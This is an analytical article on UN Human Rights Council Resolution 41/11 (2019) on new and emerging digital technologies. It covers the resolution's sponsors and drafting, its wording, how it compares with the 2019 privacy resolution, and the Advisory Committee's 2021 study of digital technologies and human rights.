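# UN Human Rights Council Resolution 41/11 (2019) on New and Emerging Digital Technologies and Human Rights

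## How the resolution came about and who proposed it

Resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, is a two-page text that the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted in Geneva on 11 July 2019. The Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to report on what these technologies could mean for human rights and to present the report at the Council's forty-seventh session in 2021. It also planned a panel discussion in the meantime. The resolution's numbered paragraphs contain little else, and they place no new duties on governments or companies.

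Opinions of the resolution's importance have varied. A civil-society assessment, Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023), calls it a "landmark instrument". It was one of 26 resolutions from a three-week session in 2019. In *UN Human Rights Council, Forty-First Session* (2019), the Geneva International Centre for Justice, which monitors the Council, lists eight that it followed, and 41/11 is not among them.

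### How the Council works

The Human Rights Council has 47 elected member states. It debates human rights and adopts resolutions, which do not legally bind states. A resolution can still order UN bodies to carry out a study, hold a meeting or conduct an investigation, and much of its practical effect comes from that work.

A small core group of states usually drafts a resolution and leads the negotiations. Other states can then co-sponsor the draft, whether or not they are Council members. If no member asks for a vote, the Council adopts the text without one. Adoption without a vote does not necessarily mean that every member supports the whole text, since a member can dislike parts of it and stay silent. On the day it adopted 41/11, the Council also passed *Promotion and protection of human rights in the Philippines* (2019) by 18 votes to 14, with 15 abstentions.

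Several bodies carry out or contribute to the Council's work. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the UN's human rights secretariat and does much of the work the Council requests. The special procedures are independent experts whom the Council appoints under mandates covering a theme or a country. Universal Rights Group (2019), a Geneva think tank, counted 56 such mandates, held by 82 people, in its review of the 2019 session. The treaty bodies are separate committees that monitor whether states comply with the human rights treaties they have joined.

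The Advisory Committee matters most to this resolution. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Advisory Committee Concludes Its Twenty-First Session* (2018) says the Committee serves as a think tank for the Council, meets twice a year and provides studies when the Council requests them. It cannot adopt its own resolutions. Its members do not speak for their governments, but governments nominate them and the Council elects them for three-year terms, renewable once. Sinopsis' *The Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* questions the body's independence, calling it a new tool in China's "anti-human rights strategy". It points to two studies that the Council ordered through Chinese-sponsored resolutions, in which the Chinese, Russian and Algerian members had leading roles. That criticism concerns other studies, but it is a reason to look at who requests the Committee's work and who writes it.

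The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in June 2011, come up throughout the resolution's history. Under these non-binding principles, states have a duty to protect people's rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. The Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights and Human Agency*, an extract from a 2019 UN panel report, points to a "critical need" for clearer guidance on what the principles require of companies that develop and deploy digital technologies, especially social media companies.

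### A research proposal in search of a mandate

The idea of a study on digital technology came up in the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee more than a year before any state tabled a draft resolution. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on its 20th session* (2018), which records the Committee's February 2018 meeting, has a research proposal annexed to it titled "Digital transformation: the impact of new technologies on human rights". The Committee works on request, so the proposal needed a sponsor in the Council.

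At first, the Council took note of the Committee's research proposals but did not act on them. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 10 Resolutions and One Presidential Statement* (2018), the Council's President noted in a statement that September that the Committee had made two research proposals in the reports of its twentieth and twenty-first sessions. The digital proposal was very probably one of them.

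The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee was still considering the proposal in February 2019. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-second session* (2019) attributes the proposal to Changrok Soh, the member from South Korea, and records that on 21 February the members discussed what to do about it and two older proposals on other subjects. They made no decision and put the matter on the agenda for their next session. The Committee was then working on eight other studies, all requested by the Council or the General Assembly.

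Fifteen days later South Korea and three other governments took up the same subject in the Council.

### The joint statement of March 2019

On 8 March 2019, in a general debate at the Council's fortieth session, a delegate read a statement on behalf of Austria, Denmark, Singapore and South Korea. The copy published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on New and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2019), leaves the number of other supporting states blank. The copy published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, gives the number as 56, which makes 60 states in all. Neither copy lists the 56.

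The four governments said that Council resolutions and expert reports had already dealt with particular technologies and particular rights, but "we still take snapshots of the human rights impact of specific technologies". They wanted a "holistic approach", meaning that the Council should look at all of these technologies and all human rights together.

The description of the Council's earlier work is fair. The Council had one line of resolutions on privacy in the digital age and another on human rights on the Internet. The second began in 2012 and had reached its fifth resolution by the time of *UN* (2021), a notice from the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, with Brazil, Nigeria, Sweden, Tunisia and the United States as its core group. It is harder to say whether covering these subjects separately was a defect, because a resolution on privacy can go into more detail about surveillance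 than a resolution on every technology can. The four states asserted that the time had come for the broader view, without arguing that the separate approach was a defect.

They asked the Council to bring governments, academics, civil society and the technology industry together for discussion, and to "consider further action", including a study of how to manage the human rights challenges. They wanted each participant to accept responsibility in proportion to its influence, and cited the UN Guiding Principles as a standard for this. They also welcomed the work of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the UN Secretary-General had set up and which reported that June.

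### Brazil and Morocco join

Brazil and Morocco joined the four lead states in the three months after the March statement. Geneva Academy's *Panel Discussion on Emerging Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2019) announces a public discussion on 7 June 2019, which the academy organised with OHCHR and the diplomatic missions of Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea. Brazil and Morocco may already have been among the March statement's 56 supporters.

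Their arrival added a Latin American and an African member to a group started by two European and two Asian states. Brazil also brought experience from the Internet resolutions. A group drawn from several regions generally finds it easier to avoid a vote, because opponents cannot so readily dismiss the text as one bloc's project. The group still had the same six members in September 2021, when the Advisory Committee's report came before the Council and the South Korean ambassador, Taeho Lee (2021), spoke for them in *HRC48 Denmark and the core group on new and emerging digital technologies*.

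The programme for 7 June also shows how close the diplomats and the Advisory Committee were. South Korea's ambassador, Ji-ah Paik, was to open the discussion. Katharina Pabel, an Austrian law professor and former chair of the Committee, was to moderate, and Soh was on the panel. The other panellists came from OHCHR, the High-level Panel's staff, the academy and the Smart Citizen Foundation. One stated aim was to improve understanding between governments and the private sector, but the programme lists no speaker from a technology company.

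The experts had offered to do the study before the Council asked them for it. South Korea's government may have picked up Soh's proposal and found it a sponsor, but the evidence is circumstantial. The timing fits, and so does the wording. In the preamble of 41/11, which gives the Council's reasons, the Council noted "with appreciation" the Committee's work on "digital transformation, new technologies and human rights", which is close to the title of Soh's paper. However, "digital transformation" was a common phrase in 2019, and other governments could have read the Committee's reports too.

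### The draft and its 53 sponsors

The core group's text reached the UN's document system on 9 July 2019 as draft A/HRC/41/L.14. The catalogue entry for this draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019) lists 53 sponsors, including the core group. By region they divide as follows:

| Region | Number | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (with Turkey, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia) | 37 | Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and 32 others |
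| Asia and the Pacific | 6 | Australia, Fiji, India, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea |
| Latin America | 5 | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador |
| Africa | 4 | Ghana, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia |
| Middle East | 1 | Israel |

The sponsors came from every region, but seven in ten were European. They included 22 of the European Union's 28 members at the time. Italy, Poland and Estonia were among the six that did not sponsor the resolution.

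The United States and China, the two biggest technology powers, are also absent from the group of states that asked for the study, as are Japan, Russia and Canada. These five countries were home to a large part of the industry that the resolution concerned. Israel, India, Germany, France and the United Kingdom did sign, so the group still included countries with a technology sector.

A country's absence from the list is poor evidence that it opposed the resolution. The United States had withdrawn from the Council in June 2018 and was generally keeping its distance from it. China and Japan both held seats in 2019, and either could have asked for a vote if it objected. The list also ends two days before the adoption. Two years later, the Council adopted a follow-up resolution, and the journalist Ji-eun Lee reported in *UN Human Rights Council Adopts 'New Technologies and Human Rights' Resolution*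 that Japan and the United States were among its more than 65 co-sponsors.

### Adoption on 11 July 2019

When the session opened on 24 June, the High Commissioner, Michelle Bachelet, told the Council that the human rights framework could help with the problems of digital technology. According to Universal Rights Group, her examples included mass surveillance, election disinformation, and the bias that artificial intelligence and big data had introduced into health care, employment and insurance. Geneva International Centre for Justice reports that she also said her office would develop guidance on applying the UN Guiding Principles to digital technologies, so OHCHR had its own work under way before the Council made its request to the Advisory Committee.

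The Council took up the draft at its 39th meeting, on the second-to-last day of the session, and adopted it without a vote. The adopted text gives the meeting, the date and the manner of adoption, but does not name the delegate who introduced it or anyone who spoke. Those details belong in the summary of proceedings, the second part of the Council's 175-page *Report of the Human Rights Council on its 41st session* (2021). The Universal Rights Group counted 20 written amendments over the whole session, all of which the Council voted down, but that total does not show whether any of them concerned this draft.

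The resolution was one of 16, out of 26 that summer, that the Council adopted without a vote. Its low cost also made it easy to support. It required $50,600 in new money, according to the Universal Rights Group, out of about $3.6 million for the session, most of which went to a team of experts on the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Governments with doubts about regulating technology had little reason to oppose a text that ordered a report and a discussion.

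### What the sponsors said they wanted

Almost everything on record about the sponsors' motives comes from the governments themselves. In March 2019 the four original sponsors said the Council had to keep pace with technological change to "remain relevant in the digital era". They also presented technology's benefits for prosperity, inclusive societies and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals before discussing its risks. That balance suited countries that export digital technology and probably made the text easier for others to accept, although none of the six governments gave either as a reason.

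South Korea has since been more open about the national interest involved. *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs press release on the fourth resolution in the series, credits the country with leading the initiative since 2019. The ministry presents South Korea as a "global ICT leader" (information and communications technology) that helped to lay the foundation for human rights norms in the field. It also describes the series as the Council's first to address the overall human rights implications of new technologies, "including artificial intelligence (AI) and big data". The ministry was describing its own government's diplomacy six years later, and its mention of AI reflects the concerns of 2025 better than the wording of the 2019 resolution.

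Parts of the account have outside support. Universal Rights Group listed the resolution among the session's new initiatives, and South Korean ambassadors opened the June discussion and spoke for the core group in 2021. Universal Rights Group names the six main sponsors in alphabetical order and does not say which of them led.

Other sponsors had their own concerns. In February 2020, while the Advisory Committee was working on its report, the *Statement by India at the 24th Session* (2020), from India's UN mission in Geneva, emphasized the widening digital divide, privacy and cyber security. The Indian delegate said that technology might be neutral, but its design, its deployment and access to its benefits were not.

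## What the text says and how it frames technology

Resolution 41/11 has a preamble of eleven paragraphs, followed by five numbered operative paragraphs, which request or decide something. The preamble contains nearly everything in the text about technology itself.

### The preamble

The UN Human Rights Council opened the resolution by citing the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Vienna Declaration, which a world conference on human rights adopted in 1993. It then recalled the "universality, indivisibility, interdependence and interrelatedness" of all human rights. This standard opening for a Council resolution also suited the sponsors' wish for a holistic approach, because it treats human rights as a single set. The Council used existing human rights as the standard for digital technology and proposed no new ones. It named no human rights treaty, referring only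 to "other relevant international human rights instruments".

The preamble next recalls five UN resolutions from 2018. Two concern privacy in the digital age and one concerns human rights on the Internet. The other two come from the UN's work on economic development. One of these is about information and communications technologies, and the other, General Assembly resolution 73/17, is about how rapid technological change affects the Sustainable Development Goals.

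Some of the best-known wording in 41/11 seems to come from that last series, which Mexico led. Mexico's account in the UN magazine UN Chronicle (2018) describes a "core group on exponential technological change" that Mexico launched in 2017 and that had 34 member countries a year later. The first resolution in the series acknowledged that the effects of rapid technological change on sustainable development "are not fully understood", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2017). In 41/11 the Council said the same about human rights, apparently adapting the earlier sentence, and added that change "may occur at an exponential pace".

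The admission was the Council's reason for ordering a study. It was fair for digital technology as a whole, but governments already knew enough about some uses to be worried. The UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), one of the five resolutions that 41/11 recalls, noted "with concern" that profiling, automated decision-making and machine learning could, without proper safeguards, lead to decisions affecting human rights. The development series had dropped its own admission by 2023, when the UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* described the effects as "being assessed in order to deepen their understanding".

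Resolution 41/11 also states that the impacts of technology depend on states' "national realities, capacities and levels of development", another phrase with a development background. Such language can be a problem in a human rights text because a government might use it to argue that it has lighter obligations than others, but the wording of 41/11 gives that argument little support. The resolution links national circumstances to the impacts of technology, and the Council concluded that states need to cooperate and to bridge digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries. The Assembly's 2023 text goes further towards national discretion by referring to "respecting national policies and priorities", which 41/11 does not.

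The Council also took note of the UN Secretary-General's strategy on new technologies and the work of his High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. In UN drafting, "taking note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), urged a review across all UN agencies of how existing human rights standards apply to "new and emerging digital technologies", the same phrase as in the title of 41/11. It also called for humans to be accountable for autonomous systems, for audits to check that artificial intelligence met engineering and ethical standards, and for machines not to make life-and-death decisions. The study the Council requested partly resembles the proposed review, but the Council did not take up the panel's other proposals.

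The longest description of technology in the preamble is a list of benefits. Digital technologies can speed up human progress, help to protect human rights, bridge digital divides, support the rights of persons with disabilities, and advance gender equality and the Sustainable Development Goals. There is no matching list of harms, and the words "risk", "harm", "violation", "abuse", "surveillance" and "discrimination" do not appear. The Council wrote of "impacts, opportunities and challenges" throughout, and left the study to identify the challenges.

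The text gives governments and companies similarly mild roles. It presents governments as affected by technological change and does not mention that they also use technology against people. It recalls the UN Guiding Principles in one sentence, without applying them to technology companies. Elsewhere it lists "the private sector" among several groups that should be aware of the issues and that the UN should consult.

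### The five operative paragraphs

In the first operative paragraph, the Council asked its Advisory Committee for a report that would describe the possible impacts, opportunities and challenges, map existing UN initiatives, and recommend what the Council, its special procedures and its subsidiary bodies could do "in a holistic, inclusive and pragmatic manner". The Council did not ask what governments should legislate or what companies should change, although the paragraph did not prevent the Committee from commenting on either. The Committee had to do the work "from within existing resources", meaning without extra money.

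The second paragraph required the Committee to seek input from twelve kinds of contributor and take account of relevant work they had already done. These include member states, UN agencies, the treaty bodies, national human rights institutions, civil society, the private sector, the technical community and universities. The list does not separately mention people harmed by digital technologies, who would have to take part through civil society or another listed group.

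In the third paragraph, the Council scheduled a panel discussion for its forty-fourth session, in mid-2020, and required it to be fully accessible to persons with disabilities. The Advisory Committee was to give a progress report there, so that governments and others could respond about a year before the study was due. In the fourth paragraph, the Council asked OHCHR to organise the panel and involve much the same range of participants.

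The fifth paragraph consists of one line, in which the Council "decides to remain seized of the matter". This keeps the subject open for a later resolution without committing the Council to one or setting a date.

All five paragraphs concern the UN's own procedure. They contain none of the phrases that UN bodies usually use to address governments and companies, such as "calls upon all States" or "encourages business enterprises".

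### No mention of AI, and no definition

The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in resolution 41/11. The text contains no prohibition, no rule on oversight and no remedy for people whose rights a technology has violated. It also does not define "new and emerging digital technologies", the phrase used in its title and operative paragraphs. The preamble mostly refers to "rapid technological change" and, when describing benefits, to "digital technologies". The word "digital" does limit the resolution's scope. The March 2019 statement was about "new and emerging technologies", which could have included biotechnology and advanced materials, both among Mexico's examples in UN Chronicle.

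The drafters of 41/11 could draw on agreed UN language about AI. The General Assembly's 2018 privacy resolution refers to technologies "sometimes referred to as artificial intelligence", and Resolution 73/17 also mentions AI. Mexico's ambassador called AI "an evolutionary and existential challenge for humankind" when he introduced that resolution, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *40th plenary meeting* (2018). The preamble of 41/11 cites five resolutions, including these two.

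The sponsors' holistic approach is the most likely reason the resolution does not name AI, since doing so would have singled out one technology. Avoiding the term may also have made negotiations easier, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### The privacy resolution of September 2019

Eleven weeks later, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a very different text on a related subject, resolution 42/15, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2019). It says that AI could help to protect human rights, but could also pose "serious risks to the right to privacy", especially when used for facial recognition or to track, profile or score people or predict their behaviour, and could reinforce discrimination.

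The two resolutions have some wording in common. A sentence in 41/11 about the need for governments, companies, civil society and others to be aware of technological change appears almost unchanged in 42/15. The operative paragraphs have much less in common:

| | Resolution 41/11 (July 2019) | Resolution 42/15 (September 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | All human rights | Mainly privacy |
| Technologies named | None, outside the titles of earlier resolutions | AI, machine learning, profiling, biometrics, encryption and others |
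| Main requests to states | None | Thirteen, including privacy laws with sanctions, independent oversight of surveillance, and remedies |
| Main requests to companies | None | Six, including safeguards, access to one's own data, and compensation for abuses |
| Work for UN bodies | A study and a panel discussion | An expert seminar and a report |
| Adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |

Resolution 42/15 is no more binding than 41/11, and many of its requests are weakly worded. For example, states should "consider" adopting laws that make companies build privacy into AI. It does not ban any type of AI. Unlike 41/11, however, it lists steps for governments, so campaigners and courts can check whether a government has taken them.

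The Council also asked the High Commissioner to hold a one-day seminar and prepare a report on how AI, "including profiling, automated decision-making and machine-learning technologies", affects privacy. The seminar took place online over two days in May 2020. OHCHR postponed the report, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, until September 2021.

The High Commissioner examined AI in four areas: policing and security, public services, employment, and the management of information online. She cited a court in the Netherlands that had banned a system for detecting welfare fraud because it infringed privacy. The system had targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods. She also cited social media platforms that had suggested the perpetrators of violence to their victims as possible friends.

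Her recommendations went well beyond either resolution. She thought states should ban AI applications that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law, including social scoring by governments, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. She also recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as facial recognition by street cameras, at least until the authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. She made these recommendations as a UN official, and governments did not have to negotiate or accept them.

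### The case for and against a broad frame

One argument for the breadth of Resolution 41/11 is that a narrower study, such as one on privacy, could easily overlook unequal access to the Internet or the value of digital tools to persons with disabilities. Another is that technologies work in combination. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights made this point about surveillance, saying that a government should take stock of the tools it already has before it deploys a new AI tool, because their cumulative effect may be worse than one would expect from any single tool.

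However, her report started with privacy and also covered health, education, freedom of movement and freedom of expression, which is evidence that a narrower mandate can still produce a broad study. She called the result "a snapshot of the constantly evolving AI landscape". The sponsors of 41/11 had used the word "snapshot" to criticise earlier work, but it probably applies to any study of fast-moving technology, whether the study covers one technology or all of them.

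A second argument, that a broad text is easier to agree on, is plausible, but the voting record supports it only weakly. Resolution 42/15 passed without a vote despite its long list of requests. In 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI that called on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Civil society groups noted this with approval in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*. By contrast, the General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2025), part of a broad series on the subject, went to a vote and passed by 157 to 2, with 1 abstention.

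The Council's Internet resolutions are a better example for supporters of the broad frame. ARTICLE 19 reported that China called a vote on the 2021 text, making it the first in the series not to pass by consensus. The result was 43 in favour and none against, with 4 abstentions. China had earlier proposed removing references to a "human rights-based approach", so it objected at least partly on principle, not to the number of technologies the text covered.

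A stronger point in favour of 41/11 is that its umbrella term does not go out of date when a new product appears. The UN Human Rights Council was still using the same title when it adopted the fourth resolution in the series, again without a vote, in July 2025. But the General Assembly's privacy resolutions have lasted too. The series began in 2013 and the Assembly added machine learning as the technology spread, so a text about a particular right can also take in new technologies.

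The main argument against the resolution's breadth is that it lets governments avoid hard choices. A government whose police use facial recognition every day and a government that wants to ban the practice could both support 41/11 without changing anything, but they could not both accept the High Commissioner's moratorium. She argued that regulation should be "specific enough to address sector-specific issues", with stricter rules where the risk to people is higher. Such rules are very difficult to write for digital technology in general, because a hospital database and a border camera need different ones.

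A definition alone would not have solved this problem. The High Commissioner noted that AI has no generally accepted definition either, and gave a working one in a footnote. She could still make detailed recommendations because she discussed particular uses, such as scoring citizens or deciding who receives welfare.

Resolution 41/11 places few demands on anyone, and its breadth is only part of the reason. Its 2021 successor has the same broad subject, yet its preamble stresses human oversight and encourages technology companies to implement the UN Guiding Principles (UN Human Rights Council, 2021). When the sponsors narrowed their focus to AI in 2023, Global Partners Digital saw a move "from diagnosis to a more substantive approach", but governments still did not take the most difficult step of agreeing to ban any use of it.

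Resolution 41/11 requested a study before asking anything of governments. That was reasonable for technologies whose effects few people had examined, but it is harder to defend for surveillance and automated decision-making. The Council asked states for laws, oversight and remedies in those areas in September 2019, almost two years before the study was due.

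## The study and the panel discussion it requested

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's 19-page study, *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (A/HRC/47/52), is dated 19 May 2021, 22 months after the Council requested it. The Committee defined the technologies and identified harms, neither of which the Council had done in resolution 41/11.

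### Who wrote it and who contributed

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee set up a drafting group at its twenty-third session, in the summer of 2019, and sent out a questionnaire with answers due by 15 October. One submission, dated 15 October, came from the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre at UNSW Sydney. The legal scholars Lyria Bennett Moses and Daniel Joyce wrote it with two colleagues. They advised the Committee on terminology and scope, and gave examples of technology that helps people, such as digital tools for migrant workers. They were most concerned about mass surveillance, digital censorship and the power of private actors over freedom of expression.

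Herbert Smith Freehills' Digital Law Group, which advises clients on digital transformation, also made a submission in the same month. The law firm introduced the submission in *Our take on the human rights challenges facing businesses deploying new tech* and emphasised how quickly new technologies were developing and converging.

An open questionnaire is a cheap way to collect expertise, but it favours organisations with the staff and time to answer, such as a university centre or an international law firm. A migrant worker whose employer tracks her phone usually lacks these resources and would need someone else to respond for her.

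Changrok Soh, who had proposed such a study before the Council asked for one, led the drafting until his term on the Committee ended on 30 September 2020. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-fifth session* (2021) records that in February 2021 the Committee appointed Buhm-Suk Baek to replace him as rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. Both men are from South Korea, a leading sponsor of the resolution.

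Sinopsis had objected to a similar arrangement in the studies that China sponsored, but this study had some checks. By February 2021 the drafting group had eleven members, from Belgium, Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Mauritius, Peru, Russia, South Korea, Spain and Uruguay. Elizabeth Salmón of Peru chaired it, and the whole Committee had to approve the final text. The study also covers mass surveillance and excessive regulation of the Internet, which drafters intent on protecting governments would probably have left out.

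### The panel planned for 2020

The Council scheduled its panel discussion for mid-2020, according to the decision reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights resolution*. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted the UN's calendar. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee postponed its session from 17–21 August 2020 to 15–19 February 2021 and held it partly by video. It is unclear whether the Council's panel went ahead on schedule, who spoke at it, or what the Committee reported there. In its February 2021 decision on the study, the Committee recalled the Council's request for a report at length but did not mention a panel or any comments from one.

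Even a panel held on time could probably have discussed only unfinished work, because the Committee was not scheduled to consider the draft until that August. Governments and others may therefore have had their first real chance to respond to a full text in February 2021, three months before the final version.

### The draft in February 2021

Soh returned to present the draft on 17 February, this time as a guest speaker. Seven Committee members commented on it, as did the European Union and six states: Cameroon for the African Group, South Korea for the core group, and China, India, Panama and Russia. Tunisia spoke two days later. No technology company appears on the speakers' list.

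Three non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also spoke: New Humanity, the Institute for NGO Research and La Manif Pour Tous, a French group that campaigned against same-sex marriage. None of them specialises in digital rights. La Manif Pour Tous submitted the only written NGO statement issued for the session.

An organisation with more expertise in civic freedoms, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), had published its *Briefer on the UN Study “New and emerging digital technologies”* on 15 February 2021, as the session opened. ECNL found strengths in the draft study but also "fundamental concerns", including that the draft gave too little attention to inclusive dialogue and to civil society's participation in discussions of the subject.

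The Council had told the Committee to consult civil society, and the questionnaire partly met this requirement. But ECNL's complaint, as worded, was at least partly about the content of the draft, and a committee can collect submissions from dozens of organisations and still describe a system of governance that gives them little part.

The Committee's decision on the digital study mentions only meetings of the drafting group and the full Committee, where governments and others could give their views. The Committee had consulted more widely for a study of women's representation in UN human rights bodies, sending out a questionnaire and then holding four regional consultations.

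On 19 February the Committee took note of the draft without a vote. It asked the drafting group to revise the text in light of the week's discussion and circulate it electronically to all members for approval. The drafters could therefore have responded to ECNL's criticism, but it is unclear whether they changed anything because of it. Neither the session record nor a published summary of the Council's later debate mentions the criticism, and members settled the final wording in private, without a second public discussion.

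### Which technologies the study covers

Lorna McGregor, in *Researching the Human Rights Impact of New and Emerging Digital Technologies*, quotes the definition that the Committee adopted, which covers innovations that "transform the boundaries between virtual, physical and biological spaces". These include new ways of turning people, objects and activities into data, distributing that data, and automating decisions. The Committee's examples were artificial intelligence, the Internet of things (ordinary objects with an Internet connection), blockchain (a shared digital record of transactions) and cloud computing.

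The phrase about boundaries is of little use as a test. A program that ranks welfare claimants does not obviously transform a boundary between the virtual and the physical, yet it can determine whether a family receives money. The part about data and automated decisions clearly covers that program. Because this part describes what a technology is for, it can also apply to products that did not exist in 2021.

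The study therefore includes AI, which the resolution did not, but its definition lists AI as one example in a broad class without specifying what counts as AI. McGregor notes that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also declined to set a single definition in its November 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

### The harms it identifies

Ajai Malhotra, the Committee's chair, presented the study to the Council on 30 September 2021. According to GCHRAGD's *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021), a summary by a Geneva human rights centre, he gave these examples of the challenges in it:

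- excessive "datafication", the conversion of more and more of life into data
- poor cybersecurity
- the spread of false information
- the spread of hate speech
- the disempowerment of people without digital access
- mass surveillance
- overreaching regulation of the Internet

Mass surveillance and overreaching regulation are largely the work of governments, so the experts were franker on this point than the states that commissioned them. Malhotra's examples do not include the power of private companies, which was one of the Allens Hub's concerns, although his list was not complete.

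AI can make several of these challenges worse, though none is specific to AI. For instance, facial recognition makes it easier to follow people through a city, and text generators make it easier to produce false information.

Some of the remedies conflict. A law that makes platforms remove false information within hours may reduce one harm on the list, but a government can also use it to silence its critics, which is another harm on the list. Bringing people online gives them access to services but also creates more data about them.

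Data collection can be a benefit or a harm. McGregor points out that statistics broken down by group can expose hidden discrimination. During the September dialogue, South Africa's delegate responded to the Committee's separate study on racial equality by asking how states that are reluctant to collect such data could tackle systemic racism. A rule against excessive datafication therefore has to distinguish the data a state needs to find discrimination from the data that helps it to discriminate, although the same data can sometimes serve both purposes.

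The Committee had to cover opportunities as well as harms. ECNL, which summarises both, says technology helps people share ideas and so advance their rights. McGregor is more cautious about the expected benefits of AI. She and other researchers think some tools could help older people and people with disabilities live independently, but she describes the evidence as thin and notes that these people rarely design the tools or choose whether to use them.

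### How much a survey can establish

The Council had asked for an account of possible impacts and a map of existing UN work, which together amount to a survey. A survey can show that a type of harm occurs, which rights it affects and which UN bodies have already examined it. Showing how common or severe the harm is, or whether it is increasing, would require measurements that nobody had asked the Committee to make.

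A map of the UN's work was useful in itself, because that work was scattered. The UN reports McGregor cites include a 2018 report on AI and freedom of expression, a 2019 report on extreme poverty, which bears on the use of technology in welfare systems, and a 2020 report on the lack of data about older people. Each came from a different expert with a separate mandate, so a diplomat who wanted to know what the UN had already said about automated decisions would have had to find them one by one.

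The Committee also had few resources for original research. Malhotra told the Council that its studies were "collective and effective pro bono work" with no resource implications. He contrasted them with reports on particular countries that OHCHR had failed to deliver for lack of resources. The low cost of these studies makes them easy for the Council to order, but it also makes the experts depend heavily on others' findings.

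McGregor quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who gives three reasons why an automated system can be hard to understand. A company may conceal how the system works to protect intellectual property, only people who read code may be able to follow it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. McGregor adds a more basic obstacle, that governments and companies often do not tell people that they use such a system.

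Her example is child welfare in the United Kingdom. Joanna Redden and colleagues found that public bodies there did not directly notify people about using data systems in this field, and relied on their duty of care to justify processing the data. Parents who do not know that a computer has scored their family cannot challenge the score or describe it in answer to a UN questionnaire.

This probably skews any survey based on published research and submissions. Street cameras are visible, so journalists and campaigners write about them. A risk score used inside a council office may affect people just as seriously but leave almost no public record. The number of submissions about a problem is therefore poor evidence of its size, and a lack of submissions is even poorer evidence that it is rare.

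### The three-part answer

The Committee found gaps in the existing human rights system and proposed to address them through three "pillars": a holistic understanding of technology, a holistic approach to human rights, and holistic governance.

Two of the pillars take up the holistic approach that the sponsors had called for in March 2019, so the experts largely endorsed the sponsors' starting point. The experts' main addition was governance, which raises the question of who should make and enforce the rules. The Council had avoided that question in 41/11.

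One example, which does not come from the study, is India's Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, a programme that seeks to give citizens a unique digital health ID. India's delegate described it at the September dialogue.

The ID number does little on its own, so looking at the technology as a whole means also examining the hospital records, phones and perhaps insurers' databases it connects. The risks depend on who can search them. The ID also affects several rights. A patient may get better care if clinics can share her records, which serves her right to health, but a leak would violate her privacy. A clinic that turned away people without the ID would deny care to those who are already excluded. Governance involves several bodies. A health ministry can set rules for public hospitals, but it may need a data protection law to reach private software companies, and patients need somewhere to complain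 when a hospital or company makes a mistake.

The approach has some practical value, because an official who looked only at privacy could easily miss the patient without a phone. It helps much less when the considerations conflict. If linking the records would save lives but also let the police search them, an official who has examined everything together still has to decide whether to link them, and the word "holistic" gives no guidance on that.

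Technology as a whole can also be understood in more than one way. The core group mostly meant looking at many technologies together. McGregor wants researchers to study each technology along with the institutions that use it, their purposes and their power. She cites earlier work by Bennett Moses, who co-wrote the Allens Hub submission, arguing that regulators should focus on people and organisations rather than technology as such. On that view, a longer list of technologies would not make the analysis much more complete. The important questions about the health ID would be who wanted it, who profits from it and who can refuse it.

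### The dialogue of 30 September 2021

The Council debated the study in an interactive dialogue, a meeting at which states and NGOs respond to UN reports and the people who wrote them. Eleven weeks earlier, on 13 July, the Council had adopted its follow-up resolution, 47/23, in which it took note of the study.

The meeting also covered three other studies, on women's representation, racial equality and terrorism. Twenty delegations and ten NGOs spoke, and terrorism drew most of the controversy. Russia objected that the terrorism study exceeded its mandate, and Israel's delegate spoke about Hamas and Iran.

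GCHRAGD's summary records very little about the digital study. South Korea, speaking for the core group, looked ahead to two expert consultations that the July resolution had ordered. India described its health ID. Panama found the idea of a future study of military technology interesting, while Egypt wanted to limit it to civilian uses. The summary records no state disputing or endorsing the digital study's findings, but it is only two pages long and certainly leaves things out.

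Among the NGOs, only iuventum, a German association, commented on the study, saying that it could have covered more issues related to COVID-19. The criticism was fair, because the study was finished during a pandemic in which governments had introduced contact-tracing apps and schools had moved online. ARTICLE 19, which follows the Council's Internet resolutions closely, joined a statement with the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), but the summary includes only the statement's remarks about terrorism.

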